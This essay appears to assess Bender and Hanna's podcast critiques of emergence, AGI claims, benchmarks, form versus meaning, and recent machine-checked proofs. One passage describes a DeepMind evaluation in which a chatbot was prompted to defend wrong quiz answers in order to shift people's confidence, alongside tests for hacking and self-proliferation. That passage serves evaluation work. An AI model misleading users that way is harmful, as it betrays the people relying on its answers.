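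The Stanford argument rests on the smooth loss curve, which may itself hide sudden changes. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) grouped training examples by how the loss on them changed during a single run. In some groups, the loss dropped abruptly when there was no unusual change in the average loss over all the text. An average over thousands of skills can fall smoothly even when individual skills improve suddenly. This finding concerns change during training rather than differences between small and large models, so it doesn't overturn the GPT-3 result.

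By late 2026, few specialists would defend either extreme. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all, and leaves open which jumps in behaviour reflect a change in a model's internal mechanism. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, proposes a sensible standard of proof. A claim of emergence is stronger if the jump persists across different metrics, prompts and subsets of the test, and if researchers can find the mechanism behind it, for example by disabling parts of the network to see whether the ability disappears. Most of the jumps in the 2022 survey have never been tested against that standard.

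### How far this supports Bender and Hanna

The Stanford paper supports Bender and Hanna most strongly on the jump in test scores. Anyone who says arithmetic suddenly appeared in GPT-3 at a certain size is describing exact-match grading as much as the model. The explanation also resembles Bender's point about Bengali. She argued that people were surprised because they didn't know what was in the training text, while Schaeffer and colleagues argue it was because they didn't think about how the grading worked. In both cases, a human decision explains something observers had credited to the machine. But the later experiments rule out the stronger conclusion that every jump is an illusion.

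The paper has little bearing on whether models gain skills that nobody trained them for. Nobody specifically trained GPT-3 to add, regardless of whether its scores rose suddenly or gradually. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) reports a more relevant argument, which proposes that the supposed emergent abilities have two more ordinary sources: larger models make better use of examples in the prompt, and later training on instructions makes models better at following prompts. The second source fits Bender's emphasis on human labour.

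The paper does not support Bender and Hanna on whether language models understand anything. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored outputs, so someone who believes that GPT-3 understands addition can say that it came to understand gradually. The rescoring even showed that the smaller GPT-3 models were better at arithmetic than their exact-match scores had suggested, which a critic of AI hype would not set out to show.

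## The podcast's case against "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here"

In October 2023, the magazine *Noema* published *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, an essay by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, who is now at Stanford and co-wrote one of the most influential AI textbooks. They wrote that ChatGPT, Bard, LLaMA and Claude had achieved "the most important parts" of AGI. They compared the models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that they say people now recognize as the first general-purpose electronic computer, despite its faults. Bender and Hanna read the essay aloud on their podcast on 23 October. They stopped to object so often that they had covered roughly one page when about 15 minutes remained for it.

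"Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here" bases its case on the range of tasks that language models can attempt. A narrow system does only what its engineers trained it to do. IBM's Deep Blue, for example, only played chess. A language model can attempt whatever a user can describe, so a general model "can perform tasks the designers never envisioned". One sample prompt asks for "equiantonyms", which it defines as pairs of words with opposite meanings and the same number of letters.

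Hanna noticed that the sentence about tasks the designers hadn't envisioned linked to a magazine article on emergent behaviour. She called it "incredibly questionable" to treat emergence as a sign of general intelligence, but said little about why. She was more interested in the history of the idea of general intelligence, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman and to IQ testing. A stronger objection is that whether a task was envisioned depends on the designers, so a model can do unplanned tasks without being general. People open paint tins with screwdrivers, for example, but that doesn't make screwdrivers general. To make their case, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig need to show that models do a very wide range of unplanned tasks well.

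Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's argument doesn't depend on sudden jumps in ability, which they reject. They cite the Stanford "mirage" paper to argue that abilities grow gradually with size. "More is more", they write, and not "more is different". The hosts skipped this passage, and so passed over the best-known evidence against emergence in an essay that used it to support AGI. But Agüera y Arcas and Norvig go further than that evidence supports. They say that better metrics show general intelligence to be continuous, when the Stanford group had measured things like arithmetic.

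### One task or many

The essay's list of tasks includes answering questions, generating stories, summarizing, explaining, making decisions and doing customer support. The hosts replied that these are all the same task, because the program takes in a string and provides a likely continuation, and people interpret the result differently depending on what they wanted.

They drew on the computational linguist David Schlangen's distinction between two ways of defining a task. An intensional definition describes the task in words, such as "translate Japanese into Thai". An extensional definition is a data set of inputs and expected outputs, with a way of scoring the answers. They complained that the essay gives only very short descriptions, leaving readers to imagine the data. The complaint is fair, because a list of tasks without scores is weak evidence of competence.

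But Schlangen's distinction also counts against the hosts. By the extensional definition, trivia and word-sense questions are different tasks because their data differ. A model can be good at one and bad at the other, as GPT-3 was. Calling both "continuing a string" is accurate but doesn't explain the difference in performance. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig could welcome the description, since one procedure that serves many purposes is close to what they mean by generality.

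Bender also challenged the essay's contrast between language models and older systems that used supervised learning, meaning training on examples with known answers. She said that predicting the next word and comparing it with the actual one is supervised learning too. She's right that every training step has a correct answer, but the essay's contrast still holds in one respect, because the text itself supplies those answers and nobody has to prepare a labelled data set for each task. Hanna added that talk of "few-shot" learning is a little disingenuous, because a couple of examples in a prompt work only after an enormous amount of training, and any errors or biases from that training carry over.

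### Who supplies the sense

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claim that language models are competent at "pretty much any information task that can be done by humans", provided that people can pose and answer the task in language and measure performance on it. Bender responded that users shape the question and then accept the output as an answer, so the success is "all on the people using it and not on the machine".

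The essay concedes part of this by warning readers not to confuse fluency with intelligence. It calls the mistake the "Chauncey Gardiner effect", after the hero of *Being There*, whom people take seriously because he looks like someone they should take seriously. Bender agreed with the warning but thought the two men had made the same mistake themselves.

Her argument is stronger for some tasks than for others. Readers judge whether a story is moving or an explanation is clear, and a generous reader can supply much of what the text lacks. Readers have much less influence on the result when a task has a fixed right answer, like the sums in the 2022 survey. The essay's condition about measurable performance is meant to cover such tasks, but the essay doesn't provide the measurements.

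### Testing for everything

In 2021, Bender and Hanna co-wrote *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, a paper led by the AI researcher Deborah Raji. Its title comes from a children's book in which Grover, the *Sesame Street* character, visits a museum that supposedly contains everything. The paper argues that benchmarks cannot measure general ability and that researchers have mistaken them for tests that do. Bender made the point more bluntly on the podcast, saying "you can't test the everything machine."

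Any test samples only a few of an unlimited number of tasks, and it may lack construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure what it claims to. A bar exam works tolerably well for people because someone who passes usually has many related skills. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig accept that this inference fails for models, and say that models which pass such exams are "of course not fully qualified" to practise law or medicine. They propose better tests, with novel questions that a model can't answer from memory. They argue that passing a well-constructed test defeats the criticism, and that a critic who also requires the system to be built in a particular way is just adding a rule.

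Hanna and Bender returned to this in December 2025, when they criticized a paper by Dan Hendrycks and others that defined AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper used ten categories adapted from human psychological testing to give GPT-4 an AGI score of 27% and GPT-5 57%. Top marks on an American high-school history exam earned one percentage point. Another test item required the model to add 40 to the list 10, 20, 30 and then reverse it, and Bender remarked that her Python script must be "1% AGI".

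She also argued that psychologists developed these tests for people, so anyone who applies them to software has to establish their validity again. Hanna went further and called any ranking of minds by a single number a eugenicist project. Her objection is to the purpose of the scale, and it doesn't establish whether GPT-5 can do the things on it.

The Raji argument is strong against a figure like 57%, which implies that somebody knows what 100% would be. It is much weaker against a specific claim, such as that a model can translate encyclopedia sentences from Bengali. It also limits what critics can say, because if no test could detect general intelligence, failing a test can't show that a system lacks it. Yet Bender said flatly of AGI that "it doesn't exist".

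Bender justifies this by the burden of proof. "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here" asks why people are reluctant to acknowledge AGI, and she objected that this assumes AGI is there to acknowledge. She said critics who find a test faulty don't have to invent a better one, because they aren't trying to build AGI or making the extraordinary claim. This is right as a rule of argument, but a burden of proof is only useful if some evidence could meet it, and a critic who calls AGI untestable has ruled that out. It would be more consistent for Bender to say that "AGI" is too vague to be true or false.

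### Form and meaning

The essay also responds to critics who think neural networks can't understand anything without explicit symbols and rules of logic, and it quotes Noam Chomsky and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig answer that networks can learn symbolic representations and can approximate any function a computer can compute. Bender complained that this ignored her own argument, until Hanna found that the essay linked to it.

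The argument comes from *Climbing towards NLU*, a 2020 paper by Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller. They define form as the marks or sounds of a language, and meaning as the relation between those forms and something outside language, ultimately what a speaker is trying to get across. They conclude that a system can't learn meaning from form alone, however much form it is given.

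To illustrate this, they imagine two people on separate islands who chat over an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually cuts in and poses as one of them. It handles small talk well. Then the other islander says a bear is chasing them and asks how to make a weapon from sticks. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick and has no useful reply.

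Bender was right that the essay's answer doesn't address her claim, which is about what the data contain. A network that can approximate any function still has to find the right one from its data. There are better replies to her claim, however.

One objection is that today's chatbots do give sensible advice about bears, because their training text includes a lot of writing about them. Bender and Koller can reply that the advice still means something only to the person who reads it. But they used the bear example to show where the octopus would fail. If a system can keep passing such tests without understanding, the argument can no longer be used to predict what language models will be unable to do.

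A second reply draws on an old view in the philosophy of language that a word's meaning lies at least partly in its relations to other words. On that view, text does contain some meaning, perhaps not much for "bear" but a good deal for "prime number".

Third, many models now train on images and sound as well as text. Bender dismissed this in 2023, saying that such a system takes in bytes and puts out bytes. That seems too quick, because an eye sends the brain only electrical signals, yet people still learn what a bear is.

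Four scholars at the University of California San Diego, from the humanities, social sciences and data science, have since argued in a comment for *Nature* that AGI has arrived. Erika Johnson reports for the university that they start from Alan Turing's question of whether a machine could pass as human in a written conversation. Bender and Koller would not accept that standard, since the octopus in their thought experiment passes as human until the bear appears. The two sides disagree about whether successful conversation is evidence of understanding or only of skill with form, so more examples of it won't settle the dispute.

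### The word "abilities"

In June 2024, Bender recorded *About That 'Dangerous Capabilities' Fanfiction* without Hanna, with the computer scientist Ali Alkhatib as her guest. They read a Google DeepMind paper that tested the company's Gemini models for persuasion and deception, hacking, "self-proliferation" and "self-reasoning". Bender objected to the idea that language models, which she described as algorithms for modelling the distribution of word forms, "have abilities to do things". Alkhatib added that the paper implied a statistical model could intend to deceive someone.

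The objection works for the paper's word "deceive", which normally implies intent, but not for "ability", since a car can have the ability to reach 200 kilometres an hour. In one of the experiments, people answered quiz questions with help from a chatbot that was prompted half the time to defend the wrong answer. The researchers measured how much people's confidence in the right answer changed. Bender pointed out that a prompt about honesty doesn't make a program honest, and that such prompts are stories their writers tell themselves about what the model is doing. But people's confidence can still shift, and if it does, somebody could use the program to mislead them.

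Alkhatib also accused the paper of a basic statistical mistake. In another experiment, a chatbot encouraged people to give a bonus to charity, and the researchers reported a small positive effect although the 95% confidence intervals overlapped. He said that overlapping intervals mean you can't be confident of a difference, but a difference can be statistically significant even when the intervals overlap. Suppose two separate groups give £1 and £4 on average, each with a standard error of £1. Their intervals, −£0.96 to £2.96 and £2.04 to £5.96, overlap. The standard error of the difference is √2, or about £1.41, and the £3 difference is 2.1 times that, so it is significant at the usual 5% level. His suspicion about this result may have been justified, but the overlap alone doesn't prove it.

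The DeepMind team found no strong dangerous capabilities. Bender suggested that the whole exercise might be nonsense, and in *AI Doomerist Fandoms and Why We Call it Fan Fiction* (2025) she called the paper fan fiction "masquerading as science". The label seems unfair because the experiments allowed for a negative result and produced one.

### Machine-checked mathematics

In episode 18, Bender granted that models produce plausible text on a huge variety of topics, but called it "general mimicry which isn't necessarily worth anything". Mathematical results from late 2026 are a hard test of that description. On 6 October, OpenAI released a model's work on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of them and settled special cases of another 27%. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14. The model had been given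 about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven.

About 42% of the results came with complete proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The computer checks only what is written, so a fluent but invalid argument fails. Bender's point that people supply the sense can't explain why these proofs pass. People are involved earlier, when they choose the problem and make sure the Lean statement is the one mathematicians care about.

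A month later, a system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence around an Anthropic model proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day of its run. The theorem implies that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question about a large body of data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin and one of the two people it is named after, announced the result in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026). The proof is machine-checked, and human experts have worked through and understood it.

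"Mimicry" in the sense of copying doesn't fit, because nobody had written down a proof to copy. The word could instead mean recombining what people have written, and there is some evidence for that. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes one of his favourite tricks, which replaces one kind of geometric space with an object from another field. The trick and two papers that use it appear in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he says "could not be farther apart". Sauer called those solutions "deeply creative". Human mathematicians also recombine each other's tricks, so this kind of mimicry clearly has some value.

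These results don't show that the models understand mathematics in Bender and Koller's sense. Lean checks only the form of a proof. It tests whether each line follows from earlier lines by fixed rules, which requires no understanding of what a quantum computer is. A machine-checked proof may be the purest example of success through form alone, so it is excellent evidence of capability but weak evidence that a model understands meaning. Someone can therefore accept the whole 2020 argument and still be badly wrong about what a system trained on form can do.

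Human understanding is a separate matter. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Melissa Lee of Monash University as saying that a senior colleague tried to read one of the October papers and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects mathematicians to find many uses for the new ideas if they come to understand them, and sees that as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of the field. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) takes as his motto the mathematician Bill Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves.

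### Whether the hosts have changed their minds

*"The AI Con" Con*, a reply to Bender and Hanna's 2025 book, criticizes them for describing outdated systems. Their account of how models work can become outdated, but their objection to AGI as a goal can't, because it doesn't depend on any particular model. In the December 2025 episode, Bender said that what Hendrycks and colleagues call a model's knowledge is "literally only" information about which bits of words go next to which others, with the probabilities adjusted by human feedback. By then, developers were also training models on mathematics and code, using programs to check the answers. Her description leaves out this training, which rewards correct answers, including ones that no person has written.

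Their public position barely changed over the following year. In January 2026, Bender repeated her complaint about the term "AI" in a National Geographic article quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026). The same month, in the Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 newsletter post "Resistance Isn't Denialism", she accused AI boosters of trying to erase the work of people who resist the project. In the slides for her February lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (2026), she urges scholars to resist calls to use AI in teaching and research. The November show notes for *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026) still put "superintelligence" in scare quotes and included a complaint about "AI safety" grifters, but listed nothing about the new proofs.

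The hosts did take up a dispute over mathematical credit in September 2026, a month before OpenAI's release. The notes for *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos* (2026) link to a statement by the New York University mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, which they describe as being about OpenAI "trying to take credit for his work". They also mention a debate between Bender and Sébastien Bubeck, the lead author of the "Sparks" paper. Whether or not Buckmaster's complaint has merit, asking whose work went into a result is a better criticism than calling the result mimicry, and it still applies when the proof is correct, as Sauer's trick shows.
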